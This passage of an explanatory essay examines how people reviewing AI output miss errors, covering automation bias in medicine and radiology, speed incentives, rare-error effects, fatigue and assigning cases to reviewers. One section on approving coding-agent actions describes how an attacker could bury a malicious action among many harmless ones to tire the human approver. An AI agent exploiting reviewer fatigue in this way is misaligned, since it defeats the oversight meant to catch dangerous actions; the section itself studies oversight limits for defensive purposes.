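Doctors who edit AI-written messages to patients also let many errors through. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes an experiment in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained a serious error. In one, the AI missed signs of a possible blood clot. In another, it mistook a dangerous complication of diabetes in a child for a stomach bug. At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. All but one sent at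 least one message with an error.

Detection rates were not much higher in education. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of correct ratings. They caught 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors. In *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, 639 participants caught 54% of the errors planted in AI-assisted writing. These errors included invented citations.

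The 70% detection rate in many of the earlier examples may therefore be too high. If the reviewer of a covenant summary catches only 35% of errors, her review saves $140 rather than $280. That is still more than the $60 the review costs, but by a much smaller margin, and reviewing lower-risk outputs could stop being worth the cost.

### Whether expertise protects reviewers

The best figures on expertise come from Dratsch and colleagues' study of 27 radiologists, which Sánchez summarises. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected breast cancer, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

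| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a test using only correct output would not have shown the experts' advantage. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but still got more than half of the images wrong. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, had a similar result. Its measure of how far the AI misled people was highest among medical students and fell steadily with experience. Only clinicians with at least 11 years of practice scored below the level that indicates automation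 bias.

Experience seems to help less when the error is in a label that the reviewer can't check by looking. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) analysed the decisions of 105 doctors with an average of 13 years' experience. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients, whom an AI system had labelled as either highly or only slightly sensitive to a new drug. The labels were meaningless; in the first experiment, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered, so they had the evidence to discover that the labels were wrong.

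The doctors mostly didn't notice the problem with the classification. They gave the drug more often to patients labelled "highly sensitive" and kept trusting the label. In a second experiment, the drug did nothing for anyone, and the doctors failed to notice that too. Anonymous internet users had made the same mistakes in an earlier study by the same team.

Acting on an AI's wrong label can produce evidence that seems to confirm it. Suppose a doctor gives a drug to 27 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive to it and 15 of the 30 labelled slightly sensitive. About 65% of the highly sensitive group will recover, compared with 45% of the others, only because more of them got the drug. To discover the error, she would have to compare only treated patients or treat some people against the AI's advice. A bank that lends mainly to applicants its AI rates highly could be misled in the same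 way.

People may defer to advice in general, not only to advice from machines. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes an earlier experiment by the same researchers, in which wrong advice about X-rays misled physicians whether the label attributed it to an AI or to a human. If people do defer to advice in general, telling reviewers to distrust computers addresses only part of the problem.

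Human review of machine output can also work very well. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This task may be unusually favourable, because errors were common, so reviewers had little reason to trust the draft, and someone who has just dictated a note knows what it should say.

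### Being rewarded for speed

In Wolters Kluwer's *US Banking AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), 34% of bank professionals named automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, as the greatest human risk. Misaligned incentives came second, at 27%, ahead of a lack of skills and the use of unapproved AI tools. Elaine Duffus, a specialist at the company, told American Banker that people with an incentive to speed through a process will probably defer to the AI "and say it looks good". The survey records opinions rather than incidents, and Wolters Kluwer sells compliance software to banks.

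One of the best-documented cases of mass sign-off comes from the US health insurer Cigna. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that a Cigna computer program flagged claims in which the diagnosis didn't match the test or treatment, and company doctors signed the denials in batches. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

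Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the process speeds up payment for routine claims and doesn't deny anyone care, because the review takes place after treatment. That is a fair point about medical harm, but a patient whose claim Cigna wrongly rejects may still have to pay the bill. If the program's matching rules are sound, the doctors' signatures add little. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the organisation should count this as an automated decision even though a doctor signs it.

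The 1.2 seconds per claim show that the doctors didn't study the claims, but not why. A later case provides more evidence about incentives. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director who reviewed other kinds of requests, told ProPublica in 2024 that the company tracked how quickly its doctors worked and had threatened to fire her for being too slow. Cigna replied that it doesn't allow doctors to rubber-stamp denials and expects them to carry out thorough, independent reviews. Both statements could be true, since a company can require thorough reviews and still measure its doctors' speed.

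Rewards for speed encourage rubber-stamping because speed is much easier to see than accuracy. Suppose one reviewer spends 20 minutes on each file and another spends four. In an eight-hour day, the first clears 24 files and the second clears 120. If 2% of files contain an error, the faster reviewer receives two or three bad files a day, and months may pass before anyone discovers whether she caught them. Meanwhile, her manager sees that she clears five times as many files. The direct remedy is to stop ranking reviewers by volume, which means accepting a longer queue or hiring more staff. Without this change, the other remedies probably won't achieve much, because each requires reviewers to spend more time.

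### Hiding the first answer

The case for hiding the first reviewer's answer is good but not overwhelming. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs to spot misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. This agrees with the 2022 chemical-plant experiments, in which only second checkers who could see the first result put in less effort.

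In Cymek's image search, though, pairs did about equally well whether or not the marks were visible. Second inspectors who saw the marks also raised fewer false alarms, 0.4 each over the session compared with 1.6 for people working alone. In a Dutch study of mammography screening that Cymek cites, radiologists found slightly more cancers when the second one couldn't see the first one's result, but they also raised slightly more false alarms.

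The main drawbacks of hiding the first answer from the second reviewer are false alarms and disagreements that someone has to settle. The second reviewer also has to work from the source, which takes longer than confirming a result, so the method best suits short, exact items. For a payment, the checker can type the amount and account number from the customer's instruction without seeing what the maker entered, and software can compare the two entries. That takes perhaps 30 seconds and would probably have stopped Citigroup's $81 trillion credit. It wouldn't have stopped the Revlon payment, because the maker and checker had the same misunderstanding.

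If a senior and a junior employee both review a file, it may help to have the junior one record her answer before she hears the senior one's, so that she can't defer to it.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer can commit to her own answer before reading an AI draft, which gives her something to compare with the draft. She may still trust the draft over her own answer when the two differ.

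In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms before they saw the AI's assessment. Some then changed their ratings because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason.

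Judging first is still useful because it leaves a record. Without the trainees' first ratings, nobody could have told which ratings they had changed after seeing the AI's assessment. An organisation could send such changes to another person, or at least count how often they turn out to be mistakes.

The cost depends on how much of the work the reviewer does in advance. In the earlier example, writing a covenant summary from scratch cost an extra $400, the same as the expected loss from an unreviewed summary, so a full independent draft can't save money even if it catches every error. Looking up only the debt ceiling in the loan documents might take five minutes. A reviewer who does this before opening the AI's summary gets most of the protection on the most important figure, provided she looks in the whole folder and finds the amendment.

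### Individual feedback

Feedback has some of the strongest experimental support, since in the 2018 experiment just expecting it was enough to remove the loss of effort. Conte and Jacobs also found that accountability can raise both accuracy and the time people spend checking. But the Berlin participants worked for only a single session, whereas employees would soon learn if the promised feedback never came.

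The feedback should tell a reviewer which errors she missed. Learning how cases turned out is not enough, as the doctors with the mislabelled patients showed. The feedback probably also has to be personal. American Banker reports that the consultant Leigh Coney suggests companies plant errors in AI output and share the results anonymously with the whole team. Anonymity spares people embarrassment, but the 2018 results suggest that a team score may not change individual effort. A manager could instead give each reviewer her own result in private.

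To give reviewers feedback, someone has to establish the right answer. If the bank has a second expert recheck 5% of covenant summaries at $60 each, the cost is an average of $3 per summary. If a reviewer's detection rate would fall by a quarter without feedback, as in the experiment, from 70% to 52.5%, the bank would lose another $70 per summary. The real effect may be far smaller than in the laboratory, but the rechecks would pay for themselves even if it were only a twentieth as large.

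### Warnings and written reasons

Some systems show the reviewer how far to trust each answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 physicians trained in AI and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus a traffic light and a rating for each case, averaged from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

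Three extra model calls cost very little compared with a physician's time. But if all the models make the same mistake, the reviewer sees a green light next to it, which could make her less careful than if there were no light. Some cases like this could occur even with an average gain of 7.6 points.

Requiring a written reason for each approval is a common proposal, but it has less direct evidence. The results on accountability suggest it could help, though the wording of the request probably matters. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared prompts that made people think before they accepted an AI's plan for a piece of writing. People asked to consider the plan's assumptions missed significantly fewer flaws than people asked to consider what-if questions. Neither group differed significantly from people who had no prompt, so a badly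 chosen question may be no better than no question.

A useful form would require information that the reviewer can supply only if she has done the check. For a covenant summary, she could enter the date of the latest amendment and the debt ceiling it sets. If this takes two minutes and her time costs $1 a minute, it is worth doing if it raises her detection rate by only half a percentage point. A box labeled "Why did you approve this?" takes almost as long to fill in honestly, and a reviewer in a hurry can paste the same sentence into it every time.

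## Fatigue, workload and rare errors

A reviewer who works alone, distrusts the AI and has no speed target can still miss many of the errors in her queue. Her attention may drift during a long session. After dozens of decisions, she may start to favour whichever answer takes the least effort. Or errors may be so rare that she stops expecting them. Rest doesn't make errors any less rare, though people tend to call all three problems fatigue. If one file in 500 contains an error, a reviewer has no more reason to expect one in the next file after a break than before it.

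### Missing errors because they are rare

People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it by having people search for a target and varying how often one was present. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of the targets when half of the searches contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

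Expert radiologists also seem to miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms that showed cancer and 50 that didn't into the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. During that time, about 1% of the service's mammograms showed cancer. Six of the 14 radiologists later read all 100 test cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the test cancers in normal work and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 test cancers missed in normal work.

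The radiologists also knew that no patient depended on the laboratory session, so the settings differed in more than the number of cancers. If anything, knowing this should have made them less careful in the laboratory.

The usual explanation is that a reviewer who rarely sees errors wants more evidence before she calls something an error, and stops searching sooner. Suppose she scores each covenant summary by how suspicious it seems. Sound summaries average 0 and faulty ones average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and she sends back any summary that scores above her threshold. The table shows the results for 1,000 summaries, ten of them faulty. As in the earlier examples, a missed error costs $20,000 and a false alarm costs $200.

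| | Threshold of 1 | Threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 8.4 | 5.0 |
| Sound summaries sent back | 157 | 23 |
| Cost of missed errors | $32,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of false alarms | $31,000 | $5,000 |
| Total | $63,000 | $105,000 |

The reviewer is equally good at telling sound summaries from faulty ones in both columns. But at the lower threshold, 95% of the summaries she sends back are sound, and colleagues who have to redo them will probably complain, while errors that nobody notices draw no complaints. She can reduce the complaints she gets by raising her threshold, but that costs the bank $42,000.

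With these costs, she should send back any summary that has more than about a 1% chance of being wrong. A threshold of 1 achieves this, whereas with a threshold of 2 she would send back only summaries with more than about a 7% chance. Few people would naturally reject work they thought was 98% likely to be right, so a bank that wants this has to tell its reviewers to do it and accept the false alarms.

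The evidence for a change in threshold is strong. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People became much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't change reliably. The shift grew with the difference in prevalence, and professionals did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, which suggests that the average shift is overestimated. The studies concern visual search, so the size of the effect in reviews of contracts or credit files is uncertain.

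A higher threshold may not explain every miss. In the mammography experiment, the false alarm rate was 27% in the laboratory and 20% in normal work. Under the standard model, a difference in threshold alone would have made the rate in normal work about 10%. Something else, such as interruptions in a working clinic, may also have lowered detection, though 50 healthy cases are too few to be sure. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that were present either 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

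Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold shifted more when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. When errors are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. In some experiments on road hazards and blood cells, the effect disappeared without feedback. Reviewers of AI work seldom get immediate feedback, so laboratory figures may overstate the problem for them.

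This is consistent with the case for telling reviewers which errors they missed. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which feedback that emphasised misses, sometimes falsely, made people more willing to report a target. A bank shouldn't invent misses, but it can report the real ones prominently and leave out the hundreds of messages saying "correct".

According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven other remedies, including having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. Only one improved the detection of rare targets. It inserted short bursts of searches with frequent targets and feedback, but it also increased false alarms. Airports use a related method when they project images of fake weapons into X-rays of bags, and seeded errors could serve the same purpose in office work.

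### When the AI improves

As an AI system improves, its errors become rarer, which can lead its reviewer to catch a smaller share of them. Patrick Hall told American Banker that our brains "just aren't good at finding a one-in-a-million error". In the same article, Ryan Hildebrand, chief innovation officer at Bankwell Bank, said AI output had become so good that he could see how people might fail to verify it properly.

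Suppose the error rate in covenant summaries falls from 2% to 0.5%, and the reviewer's detection rate falls from 70% to 40% as a result. Missed errors then fall from six to three per 1,000 summaries. The bank is better off, but its missed errors have fallen by only half, while the AI's errors have fallen by three quarters.

The review may no longer be worth its cost. It used to save $280 per summary and now saves $40, while the reviewer's time still costs $60. A bank that updated the AI's error rate but kept using the reviewer's earlier detection rate of 70% would estimate the saving at $70 and keep paying for a review that loses money.

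If the volume of work stays the same, missed errors increase only if the reviewer's miss rate grows by a larger factor than the AI's error rate shrinks. A reviewer who missed 30% of errors can at worst miss all of them, so cutting the AI's errors by more than 70% always reduces the number missed. The greater danger is that the bank trusts the improved AI with larger payments while still assuming that its reviewer catches the same share of errors as when they were common.

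### Attention during a session

During the Second World War, radar operators detected fewer submarines and aircraft after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two positions instead of one. They also did worse after about half an hour. Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement, and it led to rules on how long people may do such work without a break.

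*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that people in the classic vigilance experiments looked for brief signals, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. A credit file also stays in view, unlike a brief signal on a radar screen, so a reviewer whose mind wanders for ten seconds can reread the page.

*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) found no clear decline in such work. It analysed how 360 experts in England read mammograms from more than a million women. The experts chose their own pace and breaks. The table compares their work at the start of a session with their work on the 200th woman's mammograms since a break of at least 20 minutes.

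| | Start of session | 200th woman |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled for more tests | 4.66% | 3.24% |
| Average time per woman | 73.7 seconds | 55.1 seconds |

The experts became faster and raised fewer false alarms, and their cancer detection rate didn't change significantly. However, the confidence interval includes a fall of about 11% in the odds of detecting a cancer over 100 women. In a Norwegian study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss, detected cancers fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases and false alarms by 19%. That study couldn't rule out differences in the order of cases as an explanation. The English researchers could check for this because, in half of their trial, two experts read the same batch in opposite orders. Both became faster and recalled fewer women as they went on.

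The experts seem to have raised their threshold for recalling women during a session, as people do when targets are rare. This did little harm in England, perhaps because the experts started out recalling many women with only slight signs of cancer. A bank reviewer who already approves nearly everything raises fewer false alarms to begin with, so the same shift might make her miss more real errors.

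The pace of work may matter more than the length of a session. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (2023), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues let 22 airport screeners inspect X-rays of bags for up to 60 minutes at a time over four months, while 19 others kept to the usual 20. The first group's detection of projected threats stayed stable at low and average workloads but fell as sessions went on when bags came quickly. These screeners could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions averaged only 35 minutes, so the results are weaker evidence about people who must continue for the full hour.

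Buser and colleagues also describe an earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez. When screeners analysed more than 5.4 images a minute, their detection rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. At a slower pace, it stayed stable.

### Judgement after many decisions

Decision fatigue is the idea that making decisions tires people and pushes them towards an easy default. The most famous evidence is a 2011 analysis by Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso of 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole boards. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost zero at the end, then returned to 65% after a food break.

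Glöckner (2016) argues in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that scheduling could explain much of this. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. A judge with five minutes left before lunch might start a case that looks short and save a long one for afterwards. In Glöckner's simulation, 46% of unfavourable cases would fit into those five minutes, compared with 12% of favourable ones. The last rulings before a break would therefore be mostly unfavourable and the first ones after it unusually favourable, even if the judge never tired.

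Other researchers objected that prisoners without lawyers tended to come last in a session and were less likely to get parole. The original team replied that the decline remained after they accounted for legal representation. Glöckner's main simulation assumes that judges can roughly guess how long a case will take, but the original team says the judges didn't know the details in advance. The dispute makes the fall from 65% to zero a poor estimate of the effect, though it doesn't prove that judges never tire. Chatziathanasiou, in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, warns against using the study to argue for AI in courts.

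*Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* (Baer and Schnall, 2021) provides the evidence closest to bank review. It studied 26,501 decisions that 30 credit officers at a large bank made in March 2016. The officers approved or rejected requests for easier terms from business customers who were struggling to repay a loan. Each officer handled an average of 46 requests a day. Overall, the officers approved 40% of requests, so Baer and Schnall treated rejection as the default.

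The calculated chance of approval for a typical loan request changed over the day, after adjusting for each loan's risk and for differences between officers. Before 11:00 it was 36.3%.

| Time of decision | Change in approval rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 11:00–11:59 | −3.1 |
| 12:00–12:59 | −4.0 |
| 13:00–13:59 | −4.2 |
| 14:00–14:59 | −2.3 |
| 15:00–15:59 | +0.2 |
| 16:00–16:59 | −0.8 |
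| 17:00 or later | −3.8 |

Baer and Schnall estimated that the officers would have approved 569 more requests if they had made every decision as they did before 11:00. About 32 more customers would then have repaid, bringing in $509,023 for the month, or more than nine times an officer's monthly salary.

This study is harder to dismiss than the parole study. Software assigned the requests, so officers couldn't save the long ones for after lunch, and the time spent on a request didn't explain the pattern. Requests decided around midday were at least as likely to end in repayment, which suggests that they weren't riskier.

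The $509,023 figure is much less certain than the dip in approvals. It comes to about $16,000 per additional repayment, but the median loan was $3,570, so large loans must account for much of the total. The calculation also leaves out what easier terms would have cost the bank on the roughly 230 of those 569 loans that customers repaid anyway. Officers usually had lunch between 13:00 and 15:00, which fits the afternoon recovery, but the bank didn't record breaks, so nobody can check whether an individual officer's approvals rose after lunch.

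*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a stricter test, using 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs care. The researchers fixed their analysis before they saw the data. They compared nurses who had worked for about 6.5 hours with nurses who had just started, in the early afternoon, when the system assigned both groups callers from the same queue. They also compared busy periods before and after breaks.

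Tired nurses didn't rely more on their usual rating or rate callers as more urgent, which are the changes decision fatigue should have caused. In every main test, the data favoured no effect over the predicted one by more than 22 to 1. In earlier data from the same service, ratings varied with the time of day in a way that resembled decision fatigue, but this may be because different kinds of patients call at different times. The study doesn't exclude a small effect, and it measured how nurses' ratings changed rather than how often the ratings were wrong.

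A bank could run a similar test on its own reviewers. The officers in Baer and Schnall's study started work at different times, between 8:00 and 10:00. If fatigue causes the midday dip, early starters should approve a smaller share of requests at 11:30 than late starters. The two groups should approve similar shares if the time of day causes it.

Studies that count mistakes are more useful to a bank than studies of approval rates, because a fall in approvals could be an improvement. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of trainee radiologists who worked shifts of more than ten hours. Senior colleagues' final readings showed major differences from the trainees' readings for 2% of images from the last two hours of a shift, compared with 1% of images from earlier in the shift. A larger study of 2.9 million examinations also linked long shifts and high volumes to more major discrepancies.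 In finance, *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* cites a study of 386,924 forecasts in which analysts became less accurate as they issued more in a day. The analysts may have issued the most forecasts on days with a lot of confusing news, so volume may not be the only cause.

### Approving an agent's actions

Coding agents can edit files, run commands and release software, and many ask a person for permission before a risky step. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled what happens when the person gets tired of answering. In the model, a reviewer catches every dangerous action until she reaches her capacity, C. Her detection rate then falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20%:

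detection rate = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − C))

For example, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 has a 50% chance of catching a dangerous action at her 50th review, and only a 20% chance from her 65th onwards. Turan applied this to 125 actions that a language model had scored for risk, and varied how many went to the reviewer. The table shows the share of dangerous actions that got through.

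| Capacity | Best share of actions to send | Danger missed at that share | Danger missed if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing every action is worse than reviewing some smaller share, because each harmless action uses up some of the reviewer's attention and leaves her more tired when a dangerous one arrives. Reviewing too few is also bad, because the dangerous actions she never sees get through. The best share of actions to review balances these two losses.

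An attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by burying one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, when the system sent 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, 50 harmless actions gave the attacker a 40% chance of success. When the system sent only 26% of routine actions, the attacker needed about 100 harmless actions to start tiring the reviewer.

Turan states that the fatigue curve is an assumption, and no human reviewer took part. The risk scores are real language model outputs, but Turan alone decided which of the 125 actions were dangerous and deliberately included many hard cases. Turan also had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict. Their agreement about which actions were risky was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would predict and 1 means complete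 agreement. Since none of these raters were human, the figure doesn't show how much people would disagree.

The model also doesn't show that people should review fewer actions in general, because it has only one reviewer, who never takes a break. If three people, each with a capacity of 50, shared the 125 actions, each would review about 42 and none would tire, so reviewing everything would be best. The 64% and 72% depend on having too few reviewers and shouldn't be used as targets.

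The approval rate for such requests is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because a very high rate is compatible with careful review. Suppose 1% of an agent's requests are dangerous. A developer who catches 80% of those and raises no false alarms approves 99.2% of all requests, while one who never reads the requests approves 100%.

### Reviewing fewer outputs more carefully

Suppose an AI system produces 400 outputs a day. The 40 with the highest risk contain four errors, and the other 360 contain one. A reviewer with eight hours can spend 12 minutes on each of the 40 or 72 seconds on each of the 400. If she catches 80% of errors with the longer review and 30% with the shorter one, the results are:

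- 40 outputs: 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 errors caught
- 400 outputs: 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 errors caught

Reviewing all 400 outputs catches more errors only if the reviewer's detection rate across them is above 64% (3.2 / 5). Concentrating on the 40 may also reduce the low-prevalence effect, because 10% of those outputs contain an error, compared with 1.25% of the full set.

The sorting doesn't have to be very accurate for this to work. Even if the 40 contained only two of the five errors, the longer review would catch 1.6 on average, still slightly more than 1.5. A random 40 would contain half an error on average, and the longer review would catch only 0.4.

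Counting errors can lead an organisation to choose the wrong review method when some errors cost more than others. Suppose each of the four errors in the high-risk group costs $20,000 and the single error among the other 360 outputs costs $500. On average, the longer review of only the high-risk group prevents $64,000 of losses, and the shorter review of all the outputs prevents about $24,000. If the single error costs $200,000 instead, the shorter review is better because it prevents $84,000 on average. An organisation should therefore look for very costly errors among the outputs it calls low-risk before it stops reviewing them.

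### When checking takes longer than doing the work

Careful review can take so long that the AI saves no time. Suppose an analyst needs six hours to write a credit proposal. The AI drafts one in minutes, with 30 figures and 40 statements about the business, and a reviewer needs five minutes to find and check the source of each. Checking all 70 takes 350 minutes. If one draft in four then needs two hours of corrections, the average time per proposal rises to 380 minutes, which is 20 minutes longer than writing it without the AI.

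In general, an AI draft saves labour only if

v + r × w < h

where v is the time to verify it, r is the share of drafts that need correcting, w is the time a correction takes, and h is the time to do the work by hand. A human draft usually needs a check too, and h should include that. If a colleague would spend an hour on the analyst's proposal, the AI draft comes out 40 minutes ahead.

Checking can be this slow because the reviewer has to reconstruct what a writer learns while writing. When the analyst copies a figure from the accounts herself, she knows where it came from. If the AI links each figure and statement to the right page and this cuts each check from five minutes to two, verification takes 140 minutes instead of 350. The AI then saves more than half of the analyst's time.

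Managers may not see the problem if they measure only how quickly the AI works. Hall told American Banker that it is easy to advertise the agent's three minutes and leave out the hours of human checking. An organisation should therefore time a careful review before it promises any saving. If the review takes longer than doing the work by hand, the organisation should improve the drafts, make them easier to check or return to manual work.

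### Limits on load, breaks and rotation

None of this evidence supports a universal limit on how many AI outputs a person should review in a day. Mammography experts can read 200 women's images in a session without a clear loss of performance, but they are highly trained and the median reading takes only 36 seconds. The credit officers averaged 46 decisions a day, and their approvals had already dipped by late morning. A bank has to find its own reviewers' capacity by testing whether they catch fewer errors later in the day or on busier days. Until then, the radiology results are a good reason to avoid difficult reviews in the last hours of a very long shift.

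A daily limit also doesn't control pace. A reviewer with a limit of 40 files may still have to clear 30 in the hour before a deadline. The airport studies suggest that her detection rate is most likely to fall then, so the organisation should also set a minimum time for each file and limit the number of incoming files to match.

Rules on breaks seem stricter than the evidence requires. Airport screeners in the European Union should normally review X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time and then stop for at least 10 minutes, according to CASRA's *Science Security* (2018). Buser and colleagues report that the limit probably came from vigilance research rather than studies of X-ray screening, and suggest considering a limit of 30 or 40 minutes. In a simulation with professional screeners, *Why stop after 20 minutes?* found no decline in performance over 60 minutes, with or without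 breaks. But the screeners who took breaks felt less distressed, which is a good reason to offer breaks even if they don't improve detection.

If reviewers can do nothing else in the ten minutes, copying the airport rule in an office would take up a third of their time, and someone who could clear 24 files a day would clear 16. Letting reviewers choose their own breaks is probably better. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend this for mammography, where the experts recalled more healthy women just after a break but did not detect more cancers. A study of novice baggage screeners found no difference in performance between fixed and spontaneous breaks. Self-chosen breaks work only if reviewers feel free to take them, and someone with a quota of 120 files may not.

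Airport screeners can also rotate to another task after 20 minutes, so the time isn't wasted. A bank could alternate an hour of review with an hour of preparing files by hand, which would give reviewers practice as well as variety. The consultant Leigh Coney suggests in American Banker that companies rotate AI reviews among teams and appoint a different "AI skeptic" each week to look for errors. This is advice rather than a tested method. A newcomer may notice what regular reviewers have stopped seeing, but may not know that the system skips amendments.

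Rotation also doesn't make errors more common. If every team reviews the same queue with one error in 500 files, each will learn to expect no errors. Reviewers might benefit more from alternating between that queue and one with frequent errors, such as the output of a newly installed system. The bursts of frequent targets in Wolfe and colleagues' experiments worked in a similar way, but they included feedback, so reviewers would probably need to be told promptly which errors they missed in the second queue.

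## Assigning cases when reviewers are scarce

Even a bank that knows what each error would cost and which errors each reviewer catches has to decide every morning who reads which file, and which files nobody reads. Operations researchers call this an assignment problem. For each case i and each reviewer j, the bank needs five figures:

- p_i, the chance that the case contains an error
- L_i, the loss if that error gets through
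- d_ij, the reviewer's detection rate on cases like this one
- t_ij, the time she needs to review it properly
- C_j, the time she has before fatigue lowers her detection rate

The bank sets x_ij to 1 if reviewer j gets case i and to 0 if she doesn't. It then looks for the choices that prevent the largest total loss:

maximise the sum of x_ij × p_i × L_i × d_ij over all cases and reviewers

Assignments must meet two constraints. Each case has at most one reviewer, so for every i the x_ij sum to at most 1 over j. A case without a reviewer goes out unread. No reviewer gets more work than she has time for, so for every j the x_ij × t_ij sum to at most C_j over i. Where the rules require two people, the bank can list each possible pair as an extra "reviewer" who has the pair's combined detection rate and uses both people's time.

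### A worked example

Suppose two credit cases arrive, each with an expected loss (p × L) of $1,000, and two document cases, each with an expected loss of $200. The senior reviewer catches 90% of credit errors and 80% of document errors, while the junior catches 50% and 75%. Each reviewer has time for two cases.

| Assignment | Senior prevents | Junior prevents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior on credit, junior on documents | $1,800 | $300 | $2,100 |
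| One of each for both | $1,060 | $650 | $1,710 |
| Senior on documents, junior on credit | $320 | $1,000 | $1,320 |

The senior is better at both kinds of work, so the bank has to compare how much better she is at each, in dollars. If she takes a credit case from the junior, she prevents a further $400 in losses (40 points on $1,000). Handing over a document case in return costs only $10 (5 points on $200). Each swap is therefore worth $390, which is the gap between one row of the table and the next.

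Giving the biggest cases to the best reviewer can also be a mistake. If the junior caught 85% of credit errors but only 20% of document errors, the senior would prevent $50 more in losses than the junior on each credit case and $120 more on each document case. The senior should then take the documents, even though the credit cases are worth five times as much, because this prevents $2,020 in losses, compared with $1,880 if the two swapped.

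The same arithmetic gives the value of extra capacity. With the original four cases, time for a third case would let the senior take one document case from the junior, which prevents just $10 more. If a third credit case arrives, one case will go unreviewed unless a reviewer has an extra slot, which is worth $550 for the senior and $150 for the junior.

### Learning to defer

In the example, each reviewer has a single detection rate for all credit cases. In learning to defer, a branch of machine learning, software instead estimates how likely the AI and each expert are to be right about a particular case, then sends the case to whichever has the best chance. A confidence rule uses only the estimate for the AI. If the AI has a 60% chance of being right about a file and the best available analyst has a 55% chance, a confidence rule may still send the file to the analyst, making a correct decision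 less likely.

The expert in this research usually decides the case herself instead of checking an AI's draft, so the relevant figure is her chance of deciding correctly.

Most earlier methods for teams needed every expert's answer to every training case, which few employers have, and ignored how much work each expert could take. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, presented a method for fraud review, called DeCCaF, that avoids both problems. It has four steps:

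1. Collect past cases with known outcomes, each with the decision of the one analyst who handled it.
2. Train one model to estimate the chance that an application is fraudulent, and another to estimate the chance that a named analyst would judge it correctly. The second model covers the whole team, so data on one analyst can improve the predictions for a colleague with a shorter record.
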